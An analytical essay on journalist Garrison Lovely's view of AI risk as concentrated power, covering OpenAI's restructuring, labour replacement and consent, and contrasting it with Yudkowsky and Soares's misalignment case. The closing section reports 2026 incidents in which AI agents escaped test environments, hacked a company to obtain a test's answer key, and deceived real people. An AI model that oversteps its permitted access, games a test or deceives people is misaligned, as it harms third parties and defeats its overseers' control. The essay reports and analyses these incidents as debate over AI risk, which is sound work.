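# Garrison Lovely on AI risk as a problem of concentrated power

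## Garrison Lovely's reporting and the debate it entered

Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn who writes about the politics and economics of artificial intelligence. He runs the newsletter *Obsolete* and published a book of the same name in September 2026. He covers the attempt by a few companies to build machines that can do most human work, and asks who is behind it, who profits from it and who agreed to it. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI starts from the worry that nobody will be able to control the machines. Lovely takes that worry seriously, but he does not think that making the machines controllable would make the race to build them acceptable.

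### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. A single system that a firm could use as its bookkeeper, programmer and lawyer would count, but a chess program would not, however well it played. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter in terms of economically valuable work, the aspect that most interests Lovely.

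"Alignment" covers two separate problems. Technical alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people directing it want. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a long essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Lovely mentions a program that was meant to remove the sorting errors from a list but deleted the list instead. Normative alignment means choosing the right goals or actions for a system. In Robinson's *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, an interview for the magazine Current Affairs, Lovely observed that authoritarian regimes sometimes fall because soldiers refuse to fire on civilians, and that perfectly loyal robot soldiers would change that. This would be a normative problem, because the robots would work as intended and the harm would come from what their commanders wanted.

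An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The misalignment framing presents AI risk chiefly as the danger that people will lose control of very capable systems. Lovely borrows an illustration from Stephen Hawking, in which an engineer building a hydroelectric dam floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants.

### Three camps

Lovely sorts the people who argue about AGI into three camps. The worriers think that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. AI safety researchers form the core of this camp, and many of them came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to work out how to do the most good. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, joined them publicly in 2023. The critics, who include AI ethics researchers, think that talk of extinction makes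 the companies' products sound more impressive than they are. They point to biased and error-prone systems that employers, lenders and welfare offices already use. The boosters expect AI to make nearly everything better and want it sooner. The best known booster is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The most extreme boosters call themselves effective accelerationists and oppose any regulation.

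Worriers and boosters agree that AGI is possible, but many critics doubt it. This partly explains why critics suspect the worriers of advertising for the industry. These groups are rough, though, and some important people belong to two of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while running the company that had done more than any other to speed up AI development.

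Lovely is also hard to categorize. He once worked for the consulting firm McKinsey, on projects for the US immigration enforcement agency and the Rikers Island jail, and later wrote about it for The Nation. In Greenberg's *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), a podcast interview, he said the experience helped push him left, and that he came to socialism and effective altruism at about the same time. He also discloses that his newsletter gets part of its money from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and says he keeps full editorial independence. The funding is relevant because safety funders have a stake in the debate he covers.

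### From the Jacobin essay to the book

The Jacobin essay was the cover story of the magazine's winter 2023–24 issue. Lovely spent five months on it and spoke or corresponded with three dozen people. He wrote it for a left that had often discussed biased algorithms and automation but had said very little about extinction. He sympathetically presents the case for worrying about extinction, then argues that the profit motive increases the risk. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, over the objections of staff, one of whom had called it "a pathological liar". Companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, while about 400 people were working full-time on AI safety, according to one estimate from September 2022.

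Lovely concludes from this that worriers and critics are fighting the wrong opponent. In his summary of the essay, he writes that the "more meaningful divide" is between people trying to make AI more profitable and those trying to make it "more human". The essay ends more bluntly, with the phrase "capitalism versus humanity".

The figures show that the commercial side is far larger, but not that everyone on the other side wants the same thing. Lovely's own history of the companies also complicates the slogan. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent organisations with a mission, and some of the people who worried early about AI responded by founding AI companies. In Lovely's account, those companies then needed money. A developer at a leading lab told him that the people in charge treat profit mostly as a means of raising funds, and that the investors then press for profit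 in earnest. This argument is stronger than the slogan because it doesn't depend on anyone being greedy. Lovely has since qualified the slogan, telling Robinson that capitalist competition had driven much of the recent recklessness, but that the longer-run driver was competition in general, between countries as well as firms.

Lovely's book had a different subtitle while he was writing it. An older description of his newsletter gives it as *Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence*, and he was still using nearly the same words in October 2025. The published subtitle is *The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us — and How to Stop It*. It replaces abstract forces and a technology that many readers do not believe in with a culprit, a victim and the promise of a remedy, so it can alarm readers who have no opinion about superintelligence. Jacobin's review of the book,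 *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), takes up the theme of replacement. It describes a man who does not mind that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, solves his team's technical problems, but minds that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority.

The new cover shifts the emphasis from the machine that companies are racing to build to the people it would put out of work. It shouldn't be read as a change of doctrine, because publishers have a say in subtitles and the 2024 essay already described AGI as the perfect employee, one who never tires and needs no bathroom breaks. The book's vocabulary reflects the new emphasis. Lovely calls the industry's undertaking the Obsoleting Project and his own position AI reform.

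### The newsletter and OpenAI's restructuring

Most of the evidence behind the framing comes from ordinary reporting on companies. Lovely has written about Anthropic backing away from its safety commitments. In 2026 he covered Google DeepMind's UK staff voting to unionise, and OpenAI's efforts to distance itself from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise unlimited sums). The story he followed longest was OpenAI's attempt to change its legal form.

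OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. To raise money, it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit in 2019 and gave it two unusual features. The nonprofit kept control, and only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors' returns were also capped, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, OpenAI (2019) set the cap at 100 times their investment.

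TechCrunch (2019) calculated that for someone who invested $10 million, the cap would take effect once the investment had returned $1 billion. If the investment returned $5 billion in total, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would collect the other $4 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $5 billion.

The 100-fold cap applied only to the first round of investors, though people often quote it as if it applied to all of them, as Lovely did on the radio show This Is Hell!. Microsoft was not in that round, as Fortune (2019) reported, and OpenAI said that later investors would have different caps. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the company negotiated these investor by investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the figure was by then in single digits. The difference matters for one of Lovely's arguments.

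In late 2024 OpenAI set out to change the arrangement, saying in an announcement quoted by ProMarket that it needed more capital than it had imagined. The Fletcher School reports that the money from a $6.6 billion funding round that autumn would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, had begun a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in this case meant all of humanity.

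The objectors included Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI. He sued, and in February 2025 offered about $100 billion for control of it. In April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets, and former employees and Nobel laureates wrote to the regulators later that month. Legal experts repeatedly told Lovely that a charity may not do this without showing that it advances the charity's mission.

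On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced, in an apparent retreat, that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* (2025), Lovely noted a hint in the announcement that the profit caps might be removed. Twelve days later he reported on OpenAI's letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). In it, OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" and said that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. The statement about investors is probably the newsletter's most useful finding, because it is the company's own testimony that they saw the nonprofit's power as a drawback.

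Both attorneys general allowed a revised plan to proceed at the end of October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, which must by law pursue a stated public purpose as well as shareholder returns. The Delaware announcement and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the terms. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The nonprofit also keeps a safety committee that can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, and a second director was to do the same within a year. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's control or mission.

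The profit caps disappeared, and neither document mentions them. In place of the caps, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that the Foundation will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, and that Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent.

Lovely (2025), in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, called the result a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on the profit caps. His judgment on governance seems a little generous. He wrote that the nonprofit alone can appoint and remove directors, but the two states' documents give it the sole power only to appoint, and the campaigners at Not For Private Gain describe its right to fire as non-exclusive. One of those campaigners, the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, pointed out that the two boards had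 the same members apart from Kolter, a more damaging criticism to which Lovely gives due weight. The overlap makes the nonprofit's board unlikely to remove the company's directors, because its members would be firing themselves. California also asked for a majority of independent directors but let the company's board decide who counts as independent. Of that board's eight members, Altman was an employee, and three others ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its growth.

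Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control held by OpenAI's nonprofit is "illusory", because the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the business. That overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman. But he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. This outcome supports Weissman's conclusion that the nonprofit lacks real control, even though the board did try to use it.

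How much the Foundation lost by giving up the profit caps depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Lovely takes a scenario from the economist Anton Korinek's models in which AGI makes the company worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have received less than one percent of that, or under $310 billion, and the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority. Under the new terms, Microsoft's 27 percent stake would be worth about $8.3 trillion and the Foundation's 26 percent about $8 trillion, leaving aside later share issues and the Foundation's extra shares. If OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, the exchange could favour the Foundation, because it now owns ordinary stock, whereas before it would have been paid only after every investor.

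Lovely goes further and argues that investors would fight the caps only if they saw a real chance of reaching them, which he takes as a sign that they now believe in AGI-sized profits. This does not follow, because if later caps really were in single digits, an investor could reach one through ordinary start-up success. Altman gave another reason for removing the caps, saying they made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI but make little sense when there are many. A company that hopes to sell shares to the public also has an obvious reason to want a normal share structure.

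His claim that the outcome was political is better supported. Both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it did not get its way. Bonta's task was to protect charitable assets, yet the memorandum's preamble dwells on jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's economic impact in the state, and the first commitment listed is to keep both headquarters in California.

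A year later, the arrangement is still in place and the sums have grown. A tax filing valued the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It gave away about $41 million that year, though it held the new stake for only the last two months. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) had announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and reducing AI's risks.

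OpenAI's restructuring made a stock market listing possible, but it has not happened yet. Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* that Altman had ruled out a listing that year, giving safety and alignment as the reason. By December OpenAI had moved the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had also cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because they had shown less interest than it expected. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay is due to safety.

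## Lovely's case that the race is about power and profit

### A machine that produces labour

In *Obsolete*, Lovely describes a machine that "produces labor itself", which he calls the Obsoleting Machine. He prefers this idea to AGI, a term that makes people picture an artificial mind and then argue about whether a computer could really think. He calls the attempt to build the machine the Obsoleting Project, which includes the AI companies and suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia.

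Lovely starts from owners' dependence on workers. A mill owner can order another loom, but people take about twenty years to raise and train, and they need food and shelter. Owners have long replaced some labour with capital, but somebody still had to drive the tractor that replaced the scythe. A machine that could do any job would end that dependence, because anyone with enough money could buy machines to do the work instead of hiring people.

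Lovely presents this as an old ambition. In *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), a book extract published in Jacobin, he discusses Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English inventor of calculating engines. Babbage wanted to watch workers closely, divide their work into measurable tasks and eventually automate it. He valued machinery as a check on "the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents". Lovely takes the history from the AI scholar Meredith Whittaker, who traces such methods of control to slave plantations. He uses it to argue that employers seek control as well as savings. Some employers would still want a machine that cost as much as a worker, since it could not strike or join a union.

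The evidence that employers want to automate jobs is stronger than the evidence that they can do without workers. Yoshua Bengio told Lovely that the chief executives he talks to will automate jobs "as fast as they possibly can". Lovely also cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of more than a thousand large employers, over 40 percent of whom planned to cut staff by 2030 because of automation. But the Forum's announcement of the survey led with 78 million new job opportunities, and employers who plan to cut some workers can also plan to hire others. The extract also reports that Stanford economists found a 16 percent fall, in just over a year, in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI. That is a steep drop, but it is limited to young workers in particular occupations and falls far short of showing that the economy could run without workers.

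The argument depends on machines replacing nearly all human work. The threshold in OpenAI's charter is "most" economically valuable work, whereas the publisher's description of the book describes the companies as replacing "all of it". If machines did nine-tenths of the work in a hospital, a walkout by the remaining staff would still close it, and those staff might have more bargaining power than before.

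Patrick McKenzie, a software engineer and writer, raised a related doubt when he interviewed Lovely for Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. He did not quite accept that the machine makes labour, and would say only that somebody turns a crank and cognition comes out. In his own trade, models now type almost all the code, but engineers still have jobs because people still make many of the design decisions. Lovely asked how far up that chain of decisions the models had got, and McKenzie answered that they were moving up it quickly. The example therefore supports Lovely's account of where AI is heading, but it doesn't settle whether models will eventually leave no jobs for people.

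### Who collects the gains

Most people live by selling their labour, and a machine that could do their work for less would deprive them of that living. Whoever owned the machine could keep much of what employers now pay in wages. Lovely therefore expects the winners to be the developers, the owners of capital, employers, and the countries rich enough to afford to take part. He calls the project "an inequality engine". In the Jacobin extract he compares the outcome to a worldwide game of musical chairs, in which people's economic position depends on the wealth they happened to hold when their work stopped being worth paying for.

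He already sees signs of this in company valuations. The world's most valuable companies of recent decades were worth between $3.5 million and $30 million per employee. Nvidia is worth more than $100 million per employee, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI are worth between $140 million and $167 million per employee. But these ratios partly reflect investors' hopes, and they leave out the people at other companies who make the chips, build the data centres and label the training data.

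High output doesn't guarantee high profits for the developers either. If several companies offered equally good machines, they would undercut one another, and much of the gain would go to customers. Lovely knows this, and has published a piece headlined *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies to Ever Reach Profitability*, about the Chinese company whose models compete with those of US companies. But cheap goods would be of limited help to someone with no income, and the owners of chips, land and energy could still charge for them.

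Nothing in the economics prevents governments from taxing the owners and sharing out the money, but Lovely's claim about bargaining power makes this look precarious. Workers won much of what they have by threatening to withhold their labour, and they would lose that threat just as they came to depend on redistribution. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the point more starkly in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, saying that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". If one to five companies each ran one to three top models in a million copies, he said, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything.

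Writers on AI safety had also made this part of the argument. *Alignment is not all you need* describes a "power distribution problem" that would remain even if engineers made AI obedient and governments agreed to allow only obedient systems. Whoever controlled the systems would control the world's productive capacity and could use it to dominate others militarily and economically. Lovely's contribution is to make this problem central and connect it to how companies behave now.

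### The Alignment Polycrisis

Lovely calls the larger difficulty the Alignment Polycrisis and outlines it in *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (2026). It has technical, normative, economic and geopolitical layers. A health insurer that handed its claims to an AI system could run into all four.

The insurer tells the system to clear its backlog, and the system closes the difficult claims without reading them. This is a technical failure, because the insurer did not get what it wanted. After its engineers fix the fault, the system reads every claim and does exactly what the managers want, which is to refuse expensive treatment to patients who seem unlikely to appeal. The patients are no better off, because the managers chose a bad goal, which is a normative failure.

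A more decent insurer could choose a better one, but it would then pay more claims, charge higher premiums and lose customers to its rivals. At the economic layer, Lovely predicts that unregulated competitors will do "whatever amount of alignment helps them compete best". This is a more careful claim than that competition destroys safety. Insurers will quickly fix an error that makes them overpay, but will be slower to look for one that makes them underpay. Competition should produce plenty of the alignment that paying customers notice, but it gives companies much less reason to protect people outside the deal or to spend money preventing a disaster that may never happen.

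A legislature could impose the same duties on every insurer and require tests of the underlying AI models before anyone sold them. The models' developers might then warn that delay would give China the lead, and the legislature might back down. Chinese developers could cite the untested American models when their own regulators proposed a delay. At this geopolitical layer, Lovely sees a self-fulfilling race to the bottom and says that people often invoke the foreign rival cynically. He may well be right about the cynicism, but the competition can be real even when lobbyists benefit from citing it. Protecting the insurer's patients would then require an international agreement or a government willing to accept the disadvantages of going first.

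In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) also treats alignment as a question about governance. He borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, which describes one party acting on behalf of another, and asks whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost". The insurer's system is a faithful agent of the insurer, but it is not the patients' agent.

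Lovely similarly connects the harms AI already causes with the catastrophes people fear. In a passage of the book that he posted on a forum, he compares a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide with a hypothetical superintelligence that escapes human control. He traces both to competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability, since in each case companies are rushing out products they only partly understand. He thinks nobody can seriously address one danger without addressing the other.

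Market power also affects the risk of losing control of AI. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, Lovely responds to the common claim that someone could simply unplug a dangerous machine. He argues that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. The model's owners could use lawyers and lobbyists to fight a shutdown long before the model had to resist one itself.

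However, problems with the same cause may need different remedies. A bereaved family can sue a chatbot company, and the damages give the company a reason to change its product, but nobody could sue after an AI takeover. The three causes also conflict with one another. Breaking up the largest companies would spread power more widely but might intensify the race, while merging their work into one government project would end the race between them but concentrate power further. Stopping the work would avoid that choice, which helps explain why Lovely ends up arguing for it.

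### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

Lovely concludes that solving alignment is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for dealing with the threat from the Obsoleting Project. The two parts of this claim need different arguments.

The case that solving alignment is "not sufficient" is strong if alignment means technical alignment. A perfectly obedient machine would serve whoever gave it orders, and Lovely asks what it would mean to align universal labour-replacing machines "in a world ruled by despots and their imitators". If alignment also means having the right goals, a fully aligned machine would refuse a despot, but somebody would still have to decide what those goals are and persuade the machine's owner to build that version. Solving alignment would be sufficient only if the term covered most of politics.

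The claim "not necessary" holds only if nobody builds the machine. If somebody does, its makers must be able to direct it, whether they are a company, a dictatorship or an elected government acting on a referendum. Kokotajlo makes this point in the same interview when he is asked, in effect, who gets to choose the values of those ten or so minds. He answers that at present nobody does, "because we haven't solved the alignment problem". Lovely's democratic aims need technical alignment just as much as the companies' commercial aims do.

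The claim is also narrower than it first appears. A ban on the Obsoleting Machine would leave today's chatbots in use. A chatbot that encourages a suicide is presumably doing something its makers did not intend, and somebody would still have to work on preventing that. Lovely can fairly say that alignment is unnecessary for dealing with the threat of replacement if he can show how to stop the project, so the claim depends heavily on his politics.

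### Consent

In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Lovely wrote an essay for TIME. He reprinted its opening in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*. He called the industry's quest both "profoundly risky" and "democratically illegitimate". He argued that building the machines anywhere would irreversibly affect the whole species, so everyone should have a say in how, when and whether it happens. He thinks nobody should even pursue them further without "strong public buy-in and a scientific consensus on safety".

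One objection is that inventors have never asked the public's permission for looms, cars or the internet. Lovely's answer has to rest on the words "species-wide" and "irreversible". A town can close its centre to cars, and many weavers' children found other work, but people could not easily opt out of an economy in which nobody needed them. Another objection is that people have consented by using AI products, which Lovely acknowledges are the fastest-growing in history. He told McKenzie that users say AI improves their own lives and still dislike what it does to the world. It seems reasonable to hold both opinions, since someone can draft a letter with a chatbot without agreeing to a machine that makes their occupation worthless.

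It is harder to say who could consent, because if the effects fall on everyone, an American vote would not be enough, and no existing body can speak for humanity. Scientists would also have to agree on what counts as a consensus. These conditions are so demanding that they might amount to a ban in practice, though Lovely leaves open the possibility that the industry could one day meet them.

"Concentration of power" describes only part of Lovely's view, because consent matters so much to him. The phrase fits his account of who gains and why governments find the companies hard to restrain. But if an honest public trust owned the Obsoleting Machine and paid every adult on earth the same dividend, human work would still lose its economic value, even though nobody would grow rich at anyone else's expense. Lovely's conditions would still apply, and he would still have grounds to object if the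 public had not agreed. He sees replacing labour as central to what the companies are doing, and his main objection to a safe version concerns consent.

### AI reform

Lovely wants to reform AI, not get rid of it. He thinks deep learning, the technique of training large networks on data that underlies today's systems, is extraordinarily powerful, but that the wrong people are pointing it at the wrong things. His alternative, AI reform, is a fourth position alongside the three camps in the debate. Unlike many critics, reformers take the technology's potential seriously. They differ from what he calls classic AI safety in not expecting a purely technical solution. The website AI Reform describes governance as "the essential lever" and the goal as "the version of AI that the industry sells, but doesn't actually make".

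His shorthand for better-directed AI is "more AlphaFold and less chatbot psychosis". AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has given biologists a powerful research tool. He also gave more modest examples on Complex Systems. The left-wing policy analyst Matt Bruenig used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build searchable databases from the records of the US labour relations board to help workers organise. Others have built tools to help tenants fight their landlords. McKenzie mentioned someone who had used his advice on writing formal complaints to appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay for an MRI scan. He thinks AI can now give many more people that kind of help.

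Lovely doesn't believe good uses of AI will win by themselves, and he wants regulation and industrial policy to favour them. He draws on Mark MacCarthy's *Regulating Digital Industries*, which recounts how, for almost 150 years, the US government responded to new industries such as railways, radio and drugs by setting up expert agencies. Software arrived in the 1970s, just as politicians were turning against regulation. McKenzie doubted that Washington still has the expertise. Lovely replied that the politicians who regulated nuclear power didn't understand fission very well either, but could call on people who did.

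The examples complicate his case because AlphaFold came from one of the companies in the Obsoleting Project, and Bruenig's databases depended on a general-purpose model from another. Lovely concedes that the Project occasionally produces real breakthroughs, but calls them "the scraps that fall from the table". A government might well fund another AlphaFold directly. General-purpose models are harder to sort, because the improvements that make a model more useful to a tenant also bring it closer to doing a lawyer's job. If a law froze such models at their present level, Bruenig would keep his tool but not get a better one. McKenzie pointed out that beneficial systems can also be dangerous, since knowledge of proteins that helps to make medicines could help someone make a biological weapon.

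A commentary from the Hoover Institution names Lovely as one of the prophets who set machines against humans. It calls this binary misleading because the meaning of AI will come from the uses people design: "We are still driving the story." The complaint is fair about the book's subtitle but overlooks AI reform, which is entirely about those uses. Their real disagreement is about who is driving, since Lovely thinks it is a few companies.

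### From a pause button to stopping

For most of the time he was writing the book, Lovely mainly recommended that people "build a pause button", meaning that they prepare a way to halt AI development in case it became necessary. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* (2026), a response to AI company employees who had called for tools to pace development, he explains why he changed his mind. The pause button had appealed to him because it seemed impossible to object to, even for people who thought AI was not yet dangerous. Once he had renamed the industry the Obsoleting Project, preparing to "maybe, eventually" pause it felt ridiculous. In the newsletter post that announced the book, he criticizes himself more harshly, writing that he had not been serious because he wanted "Very Serious People" to take him seriously.

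Lovely has a good argument against settling for a pause, although giving its target a more alarming name does not weaken the proposal. A pause gives researchers time to make the machine safe. If they succeed, the companies can resume work and then replace everyone safely, without asking. Anyone who accepts Lovely's points about labour and consent should therefore find a pause insufficient, however well it works.

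The stop Lovely described to McKenzie need not be permanent. The industry could later win public support and demonstrate that the machine was safe enough to build. The main difference from a pause button, which lets work continue until somebody shows that it should halt, is that Lovely's plan puts the burden of proof on the companies. His plan is less radical than the word "stop" suggests, but much more demanding than anything the companies' own staff had asked for.

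Lovely admits that he first had to convince himself that stopping was possible. The money going into the project is the best reason to think both that it might succeed and that nobody can prevent it. He says growing public concern about AI and the history of the Nuclear Freeze movement changed his mind. The movement grew out of arms control researcher Randall Forsberg's 1980 proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York in June 1982, and voters in several states backed a freeze that autumn. Ronald Reagan, who had taken office committed to a military build-up, signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Lovely says the movement "got Reagan to about-face on arms control".

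The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), also gives the protesters much of the credit. He argues that popular pressure in America and Europe pushed the Reagan administration towards arms control and made careless talk of fighting a nuclear war politically damaging. But he also gives a large share of the credit to Gorbachev, whom Lovely's short version leaves out. Reagan's own horror of nuclear war, which predated the movement, must also have made him easier to persuade.

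The precedent supports Lovely's decision to ask for what he wants. The Freeze was a blunt demand that many experts thought naive, but it was simple enough to put on a ballot. Still, the superpowers never adopted it and kept building weapons. The campaigners also had an advantage that Lovely's readers lack, because governments owned the missiles and Congress voted on their funding every year, so a movement could press its representatives to stop paying. Private companies fund most AI development, so campaigners would have to win a law forbidding it.

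## The case for treating misalignment as the main danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want such a law, but their reason has little to do with who owns the AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worried about advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task, would kill everybody, including its builders, if it were built with anything like today's methods.

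### An owner who cannot give orders

The argument starts from how companies make AI models. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's answers score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from the numbers or the scores what the model will pursue in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food and eventually produced people who buy calorie-free sweeteners.

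Odd goals are a nuisance in a weak system, but a superintelligence that had them could outplan anyone who tried to stop it, and would have its own uses for the land and energy that people need. Trial and error won't help, because engineers can safely test only systems too weak to escape, but they need to know how a system behaves once it is strong enough to escape. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can retrieve for repairs.

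If they are right, owning a superintelligence brings no lasting power, because the owner could not control it. The despots Lovely worries about would be as helpless as everyone else. Nationalising the company or handing it to its workers would not change the model itself.

But the argument covers only machines that nobody can control, and controllable ones may come first. An AI could be capable enough to run a police state while still obeying its owner, who could use that power in the meantime to block any ban. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of disaster, but someone who puts the chance of losing control at one in five also has to consider the four-in-five chance that somebody keeps it. Their argument is convincing on the need for control, whoever the owner is, but less convincing on whether misalignment is a greater danger than concentrated power.

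Many researchers who share the worry are less certain of the outcome. For *The AI Doomers Feel Undeterred*, published by MIT Technology Review in December 2025, Lovely interviewed Hinton, Bengio and Kokotajlo, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who removed Altman. Many commentators were then calling AI a bubble, but a slowdown would not have removed the worry, which is about what happens when very capable machines arrive, however long they take. Russell has argued for years that if astronomers saw an asteroid due to hit the earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting until the forty-ninth to act. Bengio has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that is trying to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Companies have limited reason to develop this technical remedy, because customers pay for agents that get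 things done.

Soares also sees competition as part of the problem. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he treats alignment as an engineering problem that people can solve given enough time, but the race between American labs, and with China, makes time scarce. He and Lovely therefore largely agree that haste is a problem. They would disagree about a machine built slowly and safely, because that would resolve Soares's main objection but not Lovely's.

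### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a supposedly secure test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of their hacking ability, and according to Lovely the break-in got them the answer key. Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether the incident would finally bring safety regulation.

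Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then lost control of some of its own agents. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes its report that 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge included unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 19 in all. Lovely (2026), in *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, breaks these down by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos therefore took unsanctioned actions in about one in five of its 43 runs, compared with one in 35 for the OpenAI model, although Anthropic has the better reputation for safety.

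In the case the institute judged most severe, the agent at first ruled out causing real harm. It went back and forth over whether it was in a simulation, concluded that the consequences were real, and kept trying to deceive the person who ran a software project. The agent had stated the right rule before breaking it, but this doesn't prove that it understood and went ahead regardless, because a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives it.

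All this fits the misalignment framing better than the power framing. Nobody at OpenAI or the institute wanted these results, and it is hard to see who gained from them. Some sceptics replied that the OpenAI models had merely followed a faulty reward, meaning training had taught them to pursue the wrong goal. Lovely points out that an AI that pursues a faulty reward and escapes human control is "a pretty classic AI doom scenario".

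The incidents were still a long way from a takeover. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the OpenAI agents did not copy themselves elsewhere. They kept running on the company's own computers, where staff could presumably have switched them off. AISI had deliberately removed some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and had given them internet access. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists both among the factors the institute thought might have contributed.

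The missing safeguards don't explain everything, though. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports safety researcher Stephen Casper's remark that none of the 19 actions came from "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with all requests, even harmful ones. The models in Britain misbehaved despite safety training. The test conditions are also less artificial than they sound. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* observes that models in ordinary use have internet access too, and that some customers and company staff already use versions without the safeguards.

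### A failure without a profit motive

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that although the tools came from Anthropic and OpenAI, AISI was in charge of the test: "the operation was theirs". Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who wondered whether the companies' earlier disclosures were a stunt to advertise powerful products. AISI's role weakens that suspicion, because a public body with no product to sell and no investors to please has much less reason to advertise them.

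Public-spirited people ran the models and still lost control of them for several days. This also counts against any version of the power framing that blames only bad owners. If an honest public trust took over the Obsoleting Machine, it would face the same problem on a much larger scale.

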